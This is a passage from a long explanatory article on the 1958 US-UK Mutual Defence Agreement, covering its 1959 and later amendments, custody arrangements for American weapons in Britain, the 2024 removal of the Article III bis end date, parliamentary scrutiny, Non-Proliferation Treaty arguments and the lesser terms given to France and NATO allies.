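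British officials have since also used Article V B to defend the Agreement's compatibility with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons in its Article I. In October 2024 Lord German asked how Britain could reconcile the two treaties. Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence told the International Agreements Committee that they were consistent because the Agreement does not provide for the exchange of weapons. His answer did not cover the 1968 treaty's commitment to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. When Lord German asked what Britain had done about this in ten years, Pitt-Rashid offered to write to him.

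### What the 1959 amendment allowed

As signed in 1958, the treaty covered information, one submarine reactor and its fuel. An amendment that took effect on 20 July 1959 added Article III bis, on parts and materials. Macmillan told the Commons on the day of signature that Britain could now buy components of atomic weapons "other than the actual warheads", according to Hansard.

Article III bis covers non-nuclear parts only if they have no general use in other products, so it would cover a detonator made for one warhead but not an ordinary bolt. It also covers parts of the wider weapon system, such as the missile, if they contain or reveal secret atomic information. A mounting bracket might qualify if its shape revealed the shape of the warhead.

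The stated purpose of supplying either kind of part is to improve Britain's "state of training and operational readiness". Macmillan described the deal in much broader terms than this wording, which could suggest only dummy bombs for practice. Nuclear material for weapons has to pass the same stricter test of necessity as design information, while material for military reactors needs only agreed terms. The United States "shall transfer" all these goods, but the governments settle quantities and dates separately, so Britain cannot insist on any particular amount.

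An American agreement with West Germany, also from 1959, shows how much Britain had gained. It allowed the Germans to receive parts of weapon systems for training and readiness, in nearly the same words as Britain's agreement (UN Treaty Series, 1960). But it ruled out the transfer of nuclear weapons, their non-nuclear parts and special nuclear material.

Together, the permissions let the United States supply most of what Britain needs to build a weapon, including drawings, detonators and plutonium, but Britain has to do the rest. A plutonium core cannot be transferred as a non-nuclear part, because it is made of special nuclear material. A lawyer might argue that a machined core is still "material", since the treaty does not specify the form in which material must travel, but Aldermaston has made the nuclear components of every British warhead. British workers must also assemble the device.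 They cannot borrow a finished American one to take apart, because prototypes and test devices also count as weapons.

Britain may also buy from American companies, but it must tell the US government before buying components or materials for making weapons. American officials then check whether the purchase involves shared information and, if so, whether it complies with American law. The same rule applies to American purchases in Britain. It prevents private contracts from bypassing the governments' controls.

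### Accounting for the material

Each government must keep adequate accounts of the nuclear material the other supplies, and of any material used with it or produced from it. If American uranium fuels a British reactor and the reactor makes plutonium, Britain must also account for the plutonium. Britain's duty lasts as long as the material stays under its jurisdiction or control. The text compiled by the International Panel on Fissile Materials does not define "adequate" or set a permitted margin of error, and leaves the two governments to consult on methods.

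The recipient also promises to use material only for the purpose it was supplied for. This promise would be hard to keep literally, because American and British uranium can't be separated once they have been melted together. The 1959 amendment, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, therefore lets the recipient substitute its own material. For example, if Britain receives 100 kilograms of enriched uranium for submarine fuel and mixes it with 300 kilograms of its own, it may use the mixture for other purposes as long as it keeps an equivalent 100 kilograms for submarines.

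The third-party rule's exception for mixed material is looser, because Britain keeps an equal amount but does not have to reserve it for the original purpose. The 1959 amendment added both this exception and the rule's stricter conditions, so the governments tightened the rule within a year of the treaty taking effect.

The treaty does not define when two amounts of material are equivalent. A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent contains 93 kilograms of uranium-235, while the same weight at 20 per cent contains only 20. It would be sensible to match the useful content rather than the weight, and the two governments have probably agreed elsewhere to do so. The substitution rule means Britain does not need separate furnaces and stores for American material.

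### American bombs on British aircraft

By 1960 British forces had nuclear weapons under three different kinds of control, and Polaris submarines later added a fourth.

| Weapon | Who owned the warhead? | Who guarded it? | Who could fire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs on British aircraft (Project E) | United States | American personnel | British crews, after the president released the bombs |
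| Thor missiles | United States | American personnel, at British missile sites | Both governments together |
| British bombs on British aircraft | Britain | Royal Air Force | British government |
| British warheads on Polaris, later Trident | Britain | British forces | British government |

Project E began because Britain was building bombers faster than bombs. Britain had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. Eisenhower and Macmillan confirmed the scheme at Bermuda in March 1957, so it predated the Agreement and did not depend on Article III bis. The United States stored its bombs on British airfields, where American personnel guarded and maintained them. In an emergency, the president would decide whether to release them for British crews to carry to their targets.

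Britain's strategic bombers began carrying these American bombs in 1958. The scheme filled the gap quickly, but it left half of the British deterrent dependent on an American decision. The strategic bombers gave up their American bombs in 1962, when Britain had enough megaton weapons of its own. Other British aircraft and the British Army in Germany had American weapons for much longer, and the last ones left service in 1992. Because American bombs covered many of Britain's NATO duties, Britain could keep more of its own bombs in Cyprus and Singapore.

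American custody was easiest to enforce when the bombs were in a locked store. But some British aircraft stood fuelled and ready behind a fence, each with two live bombs on board. Once one of these aircraft took off, its British crew had physical possession of the bombs.

In 1959 American officials faced this problem directly, because they were considering nuclear weapons for the air defence of Britain. A president could hardly authorise a formal transfer in the few minutes before Soviet bombers arrived. In June a US Department of Defense paper proposed "control without physical custody". British crews could fire American-owned weapons, but only at a target that the American commander in Europe, or a senior representative, had confirmed as hostile. An October proposal would have kept the weapons in American custody on the ground, even after loading. They could fly only when the Royal Air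 Force had declared an alert under agreed criteria, and the Americans could remove or destroy them.

The governments kept the detailed storage rules secret. In 1960, Trueheart sent Washington a British redraft of an American text on weapons for British forces in NATO (*NATO Atomic Stockpile Agreement*). The Foreign Office wanted an exchange of letters instead of an agreement, to avoid the United Nations registration requirement that had troubled negotiators in 1946. British defence officials also asked for less specific terms, so that they would not have to rewrite the document after future developments.

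### Thor and the two keys

Britain also had sixty American Thor missiles at twenty air stations between 1959 and 1963. Macmillan had told the Commons in March 1957 that the missiles were for use by British forces, according to Hansard (1957). Emrys Hughes, an MP, asked what Macmillan had told Eisenhower about the extra danger to Britain of becoming a launching site.

British crews operated the missiles, but the warheads remained American. Storing all the warheads at one American base would have made custody simple, but getting the missiles ready would have taken up to 57 hours, far too slow against a Soviet missile attack. The two air forces instead used a two-key system, which cut the time to fifteen minutes. A British officer's key started the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

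A nuclear launch therefore required both governments to act. American control lasted longer than under Project E, where it effectively ended at take-off. In May 1959 British officers still wanted to know exactly who would do what with the warhead, because they could not rehearse properly otherwise.

The two governments also wanted Thor for different reasons. The dual-key system suited the Americans, who regarded the missile as an addition to their own bomber force, better than it suited the British, who saw it as a step towards an independent deterrent.

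### Who had to be asked?

Britain had no second key for the American bombers based there and relied on promises, which the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has traced from Truman onwards. In 1950 Truman assured Attlee that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain unless the United States was under attack, but he refused to put this in writing. A communiqué of 1952 made the use of the British bases a matter for "joint decision" in the light of the circumstances at the time. Because of that qualification, a president could act alone if he thought there was no time to talk.

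In June 1958, weeks before the Agreement, officials wrote down how the two leaders would consult. If radar showed an attack coming, commanders could send bombers as far as a fixed line, but the crews needed definite orders to cross it. Eisenhower still would not accept a British veto. When American Polaris submarines came to Scotland, he promised not to launch missiles from British waters without British consent, but rejected Macmillan's proposal to extend joint control to a hundred miles out. The British asked each new president to renew the promises.

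In 1965 the American and British governments agreed to consult about American depth bombs stored in Britain for the Dutch navy. Prime Minister Harold Wilson wanted the two governments to decide jointly whether to release the bombs to the Dutch. The Dutch did not know about the basic understanding between London and Washington.

The British were less keen on joint decisions about their own weapons. In February 1961 Kennedy accepted a British change that excluded British bombers carrying British weapons from joint decisions. Britain therefore kept much the same freedom over its own bombs that the Americans had insisted on for theirs.

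This applied to Red Snow as well, even though its design was American. Britain owned the warhead, British forces guarded it, and the British government could order its use. The treaty gave the Americans no way to prevent that use, though an American lawyer might have argued that using the warhead against American wishes would break the "mutual interests" limit in Article V C.

### Polaris and Trident

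According to Martins's *The nuclear question*, Macmillan secured a deal at Nassau in December 1962, after Kennedy cancelled Skybolt, under which Britain would get Polaris missiles but include them in a planned multilateral NATO force, except where "supreme national interests" were at stake. This exception kept the missiles under British control in the cases that mattered most. In 1960 the Defence Secretary, Harold Watkinson, had refused to put British nuclear forces under joint European control because Britain could not then be sure of a quick decision to use them. The planned NATO force was never created.

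The Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 put the missile purchase into effect. Britain buys the missiles under this agreement and receives help with the warheads under the separate Mutual Defence Agreement. Britain put Polaris into four submarines, each with sixteen missiles, and each missile could carry three British warheads. The force was in service from 1968 to 1996. The governments later extended the sales agreement to Trident, the successor to Polaris.

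Thor and Polaris were both American missiles in British hands, but only Thor needed an American key, because its warheads were American and American law required the United States to keep custody of its own weapons. The Polaris warheads were built at Aldermaston and were British property from the start. Britain's work on the nuclear components therefore allows it to fire the weapon without American permission, even when the design is largely American.

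### Is the British force independent?

Pitt-Rashid told the International Agreements Committee that the deterrent is under the "complete political control of the British Prime Minister". Lord Howell of Guildford was not satisfied, and suggested that other countries might see a Britain that could not have a nuclear force without American parts. Both could be right, because the Prime Minister may have full control over ordering a launch today even if Britain could not sustain the force without those parts.

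The evidence that Britain controls the launch of its own weapons is fairly good. Kennedy accepted in 1961 that joint decisions would not cover British weapons. American officials at the time believed, correctly according to the National Security Archive, that Britain wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union if Washington did not come to its aid, and an American veto would have defeated that purpose. This shows what the two governments intended, but outsiders cannot inspect a Trident submarine's firing system to confirm British control.

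The case for independence of supply is much weaker. British submarines draw their Trident missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy in Georgia, and the missiles go back there for maintenance. The warheads use American non-nuclear parts, and any tritium in them decays. If supplies stopped, a submarine already at sea could still fire, but Britain would find it harder each year to keep another ready to replace it. How long Britain could do this depends on the condition of the missiles, the stocks of parts and how quickly British factories could make more.

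When Kennedy cancelled Skybolt, every British bomb in service still worked and Macmillan could still order its use. But Britain had lost the missile it was counting on to keep its bombers effective, and Martins concludes that this directly compromised its nuclear independence.

Britain caused some of the weakness itself. Lord Fox pointed out to Pitt-Rashid that in 1958 Britain had a large civil nuclear industry, which gave the weapons programme more expertise to draw on, and that this industry has since almost disappeared. Pitt-Rashid replied that Aldermaston alone employs about 7,000 people, but agreed that more expertise would be welcome. He said Britain was now rebuilding capabilities it had not pushed hard in the 1990s and 2000s, and planned to double the number of apprentices and graduates entering the civil and defence nuclear sectors.

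An American threat to stop supplies would probably matter little to a prime minister deciding whether to answer a nuclear attack, because the country would have far more urgent problems than the following year's spare parts. The threat would matter much more in peacetime, when a president wanted British support on another question and the next shipment was due.

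## How is the agreement renewed, and how can it end?

Before November 2024, the article that permits the US to supply Britain with warhead parts and nuclear material, Article III bis, had an end date. The two governments had to amend the treaty each time they wanted to extend it, so an American president could have stopped the supply by letting the article expire. The exchange of design information under Article II had no end date.

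Ministers and MPs have often mistaken the expiry of Article III bis for the expiry of the whole agreement. In 1984 a minister, Tim Renton, told the Commons that the latest amendment had extended the agreement itself until 31 December 1994, according to Hansard's *Agreement for Co-operation on the Safety*. Ten years later David Davis correctly told the Labour MP Llew Smith, in a letter printed in Hansard's *Mutual Defence Agreement*, that the main part of the treaty had no time limit and only Article III bis needed periodic amendment. Yet in September 2024 MPs tabled a motion that again referred to a ten-year extension of the whole agreement expiring that year. If the two governments had missed the deadline of 31 December 2024, the United States could no longer have sent Britain a warhead's detonators under Article III bis, but it could still have sent the drawings.

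The original Article III also had a time limit, which gave Britain ten years to buy submarine reactor cores and uranium. That period ended in 1968, but the wording stayed in the treaty until the 2014 amendment, published by the UK government, deleted it. The same amendment removed the limit of a single reactor by changing "one complete" submarine reactor plant to plants in general. The naval terms became reciprocal ten years later.

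### The ten amendments

Most of the dates below come from ministers' answers to MPs. Hansard (1983) has several of the signature dates, and in a January 1995 answer, also in Hansard, Davis listed the dates of entry into force from 1969 to 1994.

| Signed | In force | New end date for Article III bis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 1959 | 20 July 1959 | 31 December 1969 |
| 27 September 1968 | 28 March 1969 | Unconfirmed |
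| 16 October 1969 | 8 April 1970 | Probably 31 December 1974 |
| 22 July 1974 | 26 or 27 January 1975 | Probably 31 December 1979 |
| 5 December 1979 | 25 March 1980 | 31 December 1984, to judge by the next extension |
| 1984 | 16 November 1984 | 31 December 1994 |
| 23 May 1994 | 23 December 1994 | 31 December 2004 |
| 14 June 2004 | Unconfirmed | 31 December 2014 |
| 22 July 2014 | 17 December 2014 | 31 December 2024 |
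| 25 July 2024 | 14 November 2024 | None |

The two "probable" dates are inferences from the five-year pattern of renewals. Two dates are given for 1975 because the two countries' records differ. Davis gave 26 January, while *Atomic energy, cooperation for mutual defense purposes*, in the American Treaties and Other International Acts Series, gives 27 January. Davis also said that the main purpose of every amendment since 1965 was to extend Article III bis, so it is unclear why the governments needed two amendments little more than a year apart, in 1968 and 1969.

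If the inferred dates are right, two renewals came late, and Article III bis lapsed for nearly four weeks in January 1975 and for twelve weeks in early 1980. The governments may have timed shipments to avoid the gaps, or found another legal basis for shipments during them. Weapons designers could keep exchanging information because Article II stayed in force throughout. The 1994 renewal took effect eight days before Article III bis was due to expire.

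The governments used some renewals to revise other parts of the treaty. In 1994 they added the duty to account for nuclear material, which Davis said acknowledged arrangements both countries already operated. In 2014 they added a sentence to the preamble reaffirming that the spread of atomic weapons technology endangers both nations. That is an odd statement in a treaty for sharing such technology, but it is consistent with sharing it with only one country.

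### Removing the end date

The 2024 amendment deleted the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout Article III bis. The Ministry of Defence told Parliament that this made "the entirety of the MDA enduring" and secured continuing cooperation. IPFM's comparison of the old and new wording shows that the governments still have to agree on the quantities, dates and terms of each transfer. The amendment therefore did not oblige the United States to send anything it could previously have withheld.

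Transfers may now continue unless one government decides otherwise, whereas under the old wording they stopped unless both governments acted.

In October 2024 Lord Hannay of Chiswick asked Joe Pitt-Rashid, the Ministry of Defence official, whether the American process for approving the amendment would finish before the administration left office on 20 January. According to the International Agreements Committee, Pitt-Rashid replied that he personally expected it would, which the committee later welcomed. The amendment took effect on 14 November, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The peers evidently preferred not to leave the decision to the next president, although the old end date would have forced the governments to act that year whoever was in office.

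### How either government can leave

Under Article XII, the treaty as a whole ends only if both governments agree. But either government can end Article II, and with it the exchange of information, by giving one year's notice.

This right was much narrower in 1958. A government had to give a year's notice and could leave only at the end of the first ten-year term or of a later five-year term. The 1959 amendment, published by the UK government, moved the end of the first term to 31 December 1969, when Article III bis was also first due to end. Under those rules, a government that decided to leave in January 1969 would have just missed the notice deadline and had to wait almost six years, until the end of 1974. Today it could give notice at any time and leave a year later.

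The change predates the 2024 amendment, which only labelled the existing clause as paragraph A and added new paragraphs after it. The 2014 amendment did not touch Article XII, and the 2004 amendment changed only the year in Article III bis. The text Butler published in 2004, from before that year's amendment, already has the plain one-year rule, so the governments must have dropped the fixed terms in one of the six amendments signed between 1968 and 1994. They may have done so in 1968 or 1969, when the first term was about to run out, but this is a guess. Davis did not mention the change in his summary of the amendments, although it was probably bigger than extending Article III bis by another five years.

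The treaty is therefore easier to leave now than when Dulles and Hood signed it, even though ministers call it enduring. A government that wanted to stop sharing would hardly need to give notice, because it could find under Article I that further cooperation no longer promoted its own security, or decline to agree to the next shipment. Notice would matter mainly to a government that still thought the exchange met the Article I test but wanted to leave for another reason, such as cost or a trade dispute. That government would be obliged to keep sharing for another year, though the other could do little to enforce the obligation.

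### What survives

The 2024 amendment added a paragraph on what happens to information, materials and equipment after the treaty ends. The recipient must still obey the limits on use in Article V C, the third-party rule and the agreed information-security policies. The security rules in Article VI also continue, except for the paragraph on channels for exchanging information, which is not needed once exchanges stop. The recipient remains responsible for its own use of what it received, and the rules on intellectual property still apply.

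Earlier versions had no such paragraph, but they still gave shared secrets some protection. If one government ended only Article II, the rest of the treaty, including all its safeguards, stayed in force. The whole treaty could end only by agreement, and the governments could then have settled how to handle the secrets they had already shared. The new paragraph protects those secrets if the governments agree to end the treaty but cannot agree on anything else.

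If the agreement ended, neither government would have to return or destroy the information it had received, so Britain could keep its American blueprints and American laboratories could keep British test data. It is less clear whether Britain could still use the blueprints to improve its warheads. Article V C limits use to defence plans "except where specifically authorized by this Agreement", and the authorisation to improve warheads comes from Article II, which is not among the articles that survive. An American lawyer could argue that the permission ended with the treaty, while a British lawyer would answer that the information must "continue to be treated" as before, and that nobody expected Britain to stop using what it knows about its own warhead. The British reading seems more natural, especially as the American one would leave Britain with weapons it could not lawfully maintain.

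Ending the agreement raises a similar question about inventions. The duty to share rights covers inventions made "during the period of this Agreement", in the text compiled by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. A British engineer who used old American data to invent a better detonator a year after the agreement ended would apparently not have to license it to the United States. The United States would keep its rights in earlier inventions.

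No court could settle these points, because the new paragraph D of Article XII requires the governments to resolve disagreements only by consultation. This keeps warhead secrets from judges, who would need to see them to decide most cases. But it favours the government that can wait longer, which in an argument over a delayed shipment of parts is usually the United States.

The governments may also sign implementing instruments to work out the details, but the treaty prevails if an instrument conflicts with it. The Ministry of Defence promised to follow the usual parliamentary procedure for any future amendment that requires ratification. It made no such promise about implementing instruments, so some changes in how the treaty works may never come before Parliament.

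### Parliament in 2024

British ministers laid the amendment before both Houses on 26 July 2024, according to UK Parliament (2024). The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object to a treaty before the government may ratify it. The Lords International Agreements Committee held one hearing, on 8 October, with three Ministry of Defence officials.

Pitt-Rashid had called many of the changes "housekeeping". Lord Boateng asked whether the word still fitted an amendment that removed Parliament's regular chance to examine the treaty, and Pitt-Rashid agreed to stop using it. He said the government did not intend to reduce scrutiny and that he would be happy to return whenever the committee wanted him. Lord Fox thought the old deadline had also helped the governments by giving them a regular occasion to update the text, and that they were now "setting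 this in concrete". Pitt-Rashid answered that the governments could still review the treaty at any time.

Lord German asked whether Congress would keep a power of review that Parliament was losing, and Pitt-Rashid did not know. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress reviews new agreements and amendments, so without regular amendments it probably also lost its regular chance to review the agreement. Its committees can still question officials and control spending.

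Pitt-Rashid expected that the Americans would not "react well" to reopening the negotiated text to keep the end date. But when Lord Anderson of Swansea pressed him on the disadvantages for Britain of keeping it, he first called the end date an avoidable "peculiarity" and then conceded that keeping it would be no great disadvantage.

The committee published its report, *Scrutiny of International Agreements* (2024), on 17 October. It regretted that it had not had enough time to take evidence and observed that Congress could examine the amendment more thoroughly than Parliament (UK Parliament, *UK's nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee*, 2024). It asked the government to report to Parliament every ten years on how the treaty was working. At the hearing, Lord Hannay had asked whether a promise to do this would conflict with British obligations to the United States, and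 Pitt-Rashid did not believe it would.

Peers debated the report on 23 October, on a motion by Lord Goldsmith to "take note" of the amendment (Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024)). Such a motion allows discussion but cannot stop a treaty. The government's written reply is dated 17 December, a month after the amendment took effect, and came out on 10 January 2025 (*Government response* (2025)). It came too late to influence ratification, whatever it promised about future reports. The committee's chair had written to the Defence Secretary, John Healey, about the reply two days before it came out.

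In the Commons, opponents tabled an early day motion, which lets MPs record an opinion but rarely leads to a debate. It objected to the loss of regular review and asked for a substantial debate. UK Parliament's *Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) lists 27 signatures, mostly from Labour and the smaller parties. At least eight MPs signed after the amendment was in force.

The 21-day deadline affects other treaties too. In a later Lords debate, reported by Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster*, one speaker called it "frankly impossible" to review a significant treaty in depth in that time. Since Britain left the European Union, governments have conceded more time for trade agreements, and they could do the same for a defence treaty.

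### Certainty for programmes, or regular review?

Warheads and submarines take decades to design, build and retire. Under the old system, the next deadline would probably have been the end of 2034, when Britain may well be in the middle of replacing its current warhead. Britain has organised its factories around American parts, so it has good reason to avoid a date on which the supply stops unless the agreement is renewed.

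Removing the deadline also protects Britain against a president who would not bother to act against the arrangement but might refuse to sign a renewal, or ask for something in return. It does not protect Britain against a president who is willing to act, so the gain in certainty is modest. Pitt-Rashid argued for the change mainly on grounds of consistency with the rest of the treaty, and said only that the programmes gave no reason to revisit the text on a fixed date.

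The loss of oversight is also modest, if only because Parliament had made limited use of its opportunities. In 2004, according to Butler, the government declined to make time for a debate and would not give campaigners an official version of the treaty as amended. In 2024 the Lords committee held only one hearing. Still, that hearing produced an official admission that the United States, on balance, subsidises British nuclear defence, and the hearing took place only because an amendment had to go through Parliament.

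The committee's proposal for a report every ten years would have kept most of both benefits. It would have given peers and MPs a fixed occasion to ask questions without putting any shipments at risk. The government's own witness saw no conflict with the treaty, so it is hard to see why ministers would oppose the proposal unless they wanted fewer questions.

### The argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty

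Opponents have also used the renewals to argue that the Agreement breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In June 2004 Llew Smith tabled a motion that relied on Article I of that treaty, under which the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, directly or indirectly, to "any recipient whatsoever". These words cover transfers to Britain even though it already has nuclear weapons. Smith also recalled that a committee of the treaty's 1995 review conference had noted differing interpretations of nuclear powers' obligations towards each other.

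The difficulty with this argument is that the promise covers weapons and explosive devices, not designs or parts. A separate promise in the same article forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, but it doesn't forbid helping states that already have them. Critics therefore have to rely on the word "indirectly" and claim that the United States transfers a weapon in pieces when it supplies drawings, parts and material. This reading seems strained, because Britain still has to build the warhead.

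In July 2004, two British lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, made a better case against renewal in a joint opinion written for disarmament groups. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. They thought it strongly arguable that renewal would breach this article, because committing to another decade of maintaining and improving nuclear weapons would move the two governments away from disarmament.

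The government maintained both before and after the opinion that the cooperation is lawful. In a 2004 memorandum to Parliament, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it argued that American data and test facilities help Britain maintain its warheads without nuclear explosions, and so comply with the treaty banning nuclear tests. When Pitt-Rashid defended the Agreement in 2024, he also pointed out that it was older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its age is a weak defence, since the governments signed nine of the ten amendments after that treaty opened for signature in July 1968. A better reply to Singh and Chinkin is that Article VI requires negotiations but does not forbid a nuclear power from maintaining its weapons before or during them.

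No court has decided the question. Article VI sets no deadline and lists no forbidden conduct, so a breach would be hard to prove, though a government that neither negotiates nor plans to would struggle to show good faith. The 2024 amendment helps the critics a little, because a commitment without an end date is harder to present as a temporary necessity. The MPs made this point in their motion that year, which described the commitment as indefinite. But the amendment also means there will be no next renewal for critics to challenge.

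### Interruptions and threats

Neither government has ever used its right to end Article II. When the United States has held back help, it has used less formal means.

In August 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, restricted the intelligence that American agencies passed to Britain. He was angry that Edward Heath's government was coordinating its policy towards Washington with its European partners. He reportedly also delayed decisions on nuclear help when Britain wanted to improve its Polaris missiles. The restrictions did not last long, and in July 1974, with Heath out of office, the two governments signed another renewal of Article III bis. The episode did no visible damage to the treaty, but it showed that a White House official could use cooperation as leverage in a quarrel unrelated to nuclear weapons.

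The cancellation of Skybolt in 1962 is a different case, because American needs had changed and the Agreement did not cover the missile. But Britain could lose its supply of a warhead part in the same way if the United States stopped making the part for its own weapons, since Article III bis does not oblige the Americans to keep producing it.

Doubts about American reliability grew in 2025. In March the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government, and commentators in Britain asked whether a president might one day do the same with Trident. Ukraine had no comparable treaty, but even the Agreement would not have prevented a week's pause, because the supplier decides when to send documents and shipments.

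In June of that year the British government announced that it would buy American F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, which would add a new form of dependence on the United States. But in July it declared with France that the two countries could coordinate their nuclear forces. French cooperation could not quickly replace American parts, and the third-party rule limits what Britain may show French engineers.

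A short suspension might well stay secret. The governments do not announce when parts are due or which requests for information are pending, and British ministers would have little reason to tell an adversary that supplies had stopped.

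## Why did no other ally get the same terms?

France tested its first atomic bomb on 13 February 1960, nineteen months after the United States and Britain signed the Agreement. France belonged to NATO too, but the agreement it signed with the United States in July 1961 ruled out any help with warheads. This was partly because of a condition that Congress had added to the Atomic Energy Act in 1958, and partly because American policy was stricter than the condition required.

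### The substantial progress test

Section 144c of the Act allows the United States to give an ally Restricted Data for improving its warheads only if that ally "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Section 91 sets the same condition for transferring non-nuclear weapon parts and nuclear material for use in weapons.

The Act does not define "substantial progress". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained it in Senate Report 1654 and House Report 1849, which accompanied the bill. An ally had to be able to make a variety of atomic weapons by itself, and it had to have built and operated laboratories, factories and a test site, with trained staff for each. Theoretical knowledge or a few successful tests would fall far short.

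Britain had all of this by the summer of 1958. It already knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, though American drawings still saved it years of work on Red Snow. A country that had not got that far would have gained the most from the drawings, but it could not lawfully receive them until it had largely succeeded on its own.

An ally that passes the test is eligible for help but not entitled to it, because any agreement must still go through the president and Congress. The test does not apply to submarine reactors, so the same section lets the United States share reactor information with an ally that has never built a weapon. Sixty years later, this made the arrangement with Australia possible.

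### What France was offered

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy examined the French agreement in public on 12 September 1961. *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) records the session and includes the agreement's full text. France could receive information for the first four purposes in Britain's treaty, from defence planning to fitting delivery systems to weapons. French crews would learn how to load an American bomb onto an aircraft, test it after loading and monitor it in flight.

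The United States could also supply parts of the wider weapon system, such as launching controls, the pylons that hold a bomb under an aircraft, and dummy bombs for practice. The agreement excluded finished weapons, their non-nuclear parts and special nuclear material.

Senator John Pastore asked whether any of this would help France improve its own bombs. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department said it would not, and that the United States still discouraged its NATO allies from developing their own nuclear weapons. John Graham of the Atomic Energy Commission testified that the United States had never helped France design, make or test a weapon. He suspected that the question came up because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just claimed that it had.

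France would probably have failed to meet the substantial progress requirement in any case. The committee had said in 1958 that a limited number of tests was not enough. France had a test site and had exploded four devices, but its first bomb did not enter service until 1964.

Relations with France were also worse than with Britain. President Charles de Gaulle refused to have American nuclear weapons on French soil unless France had complete control of them, and some American air units had left the country. Representative James Van Zandt recalled that the committee had worried for years about French security. U. Alexis Johnson replied that the administration was satisfied with the security measures. In a separate statement, Gerald Johnson of the Defense Department listed a continuing review of France's security system among the controls. The public text of Britain's treaty does not provide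 for such a review.

President Kennedy evidently wanted a check of his own. On 10 August 1961, two weeks after the French agreement was signed and before he sent it to Congress, he issued the order that gives a president fifteen days to disapprove findings on planning and training information. The order applied to all allies, but the timing suggests he was thinking of France. Such decisions needed care because, as Pastore told the witnesses, "once the information is given then it has been released and that is it".

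Under a separate 1959 agreement, the United States supplied France with nuclear fuel for a land-based prototype submarine reactor, whereas Britain received a complete American reactor and the information needed to build more.

Eisenhower sent Congress an agreement with Italy on planning and training on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Similar agreements already existed with West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey. Even these limited exchanges had critics. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Opposes Atom Data Exchange* (1959) reports that William Davidon, chair of the Chicago branch of a scientists' group, testified against the 1959 agreements with seven allies, including Britain.

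### Did the test limit proliferation or reward it?

Supporters of the test can point out that American help with warheads created no new nuclear power, but that follows almost automatically from limiting help to existing nuclear powers. Critics can answer that the test rewarded Britain for building weapons and encouraged other allies to do the same. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what countries did because of the test.

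The French programme was already under way when Congress passed the amendment at the end of June 1958, so the amendment did not prompt it. French governments had been preparing for a bomb since the mid-1950s, and that April Prime Minister Félix Gaillard had ordered a first test for early 1960. The hope of getting Britain's terms may have strengthened de Gaulle's determination to continue, but he had other reasons, above all his doubt that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

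France built a hydrogen bomb without American help, though the lack of help may have slowed it down. It took eight and a half years between its first atomic test and its first hydrogen bomb test in August 1968, while Britain took about five. But China took less than three years, also without American help, so the lack of help cannot fully explain France's delay.

The first French nuclear test did not win France any help with warhead design. Around that time, the White House said it was not preparing any change to the Act to allow more sharing of weapons or weapon information. By the end of 1968, France had a nuclear force in service and a working hydrogen bomb, which should have been enough to qualify under the Act, but it still received no treaty like Britain's. An ally that built a bomb mainly to obtain American designs would therefore have spent heavily without knowing whether a future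 president would be willing to share them.

The test is easier to defend for allies that never built weapons. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). American officials worried most about West Germany. Under the broader power that Eisenhower had wanted in 1957, the German government could have asked for the same help as Britain, and a refusal would have looked like a judgement on Germany. The test let presidents give the less insulting answer that Germany did not meet a condition set by Congress.

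Even so, the test probably played only a small part in keeping West Germany from building a bomb. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and it depended on American protection. The test blocked some assistance, but a country with Germany's industry could have built a bomb without it.

### A part in using American weapons

The United States also tried to make building their own bombs less attractive to allies by giving them a role in using American ones. In December 1957, NATO leaders agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe. The US president would decide whether to release them, and allied forces would then help to deliver them. By 1960 there were thousands in Europe. Alberque describes a later American plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear force as partly a way to give West Germany more say and remove its reasons for wanting an independent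 arsenal. When that plan failed, a permanent NATO committee for nuclear planning replaced it.

Allies could not plan or train for this role without some secret information. The NATO agreement on atomic information, signed in Paris in 1964, gave them common rules. It replaced a narrower 1955 agreement and took effect on 12 March 1965, according to the White House's *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation* (2013). It covers the same four purposes as the French agreement, but it does not let the United States transfer even the pylons and launching controls that France could receive.

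| | Britain | France and similar NATO allies | NATO agreement of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for planning and training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parts of the wider weapon system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warhead design and parts | Yes | No | No |
| Who judges whether planning information is necessary? | Both governments | Both governments | United States |

Under the NATO agreement, the United States alone decides what information the alliance needs. NATO may pass it to member governments unless the Americans object, but only the people working on the relevant NATO task may see it. Suppose a Danish officer receives figures on the yield of an American bomb. Denmark may send the figures back to NATO but may not give them directly to Norway without American permission. Britain's third-party rule is similar, but under the NATO agreement the recipients all belong to one alliance and may all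 need the same information.

The other members promise to share their own atomic information only "to the extent they deem necessary". The agreement ends only if all members consent or a new agreement replaces it, and the duty to protect information continues afterwards.

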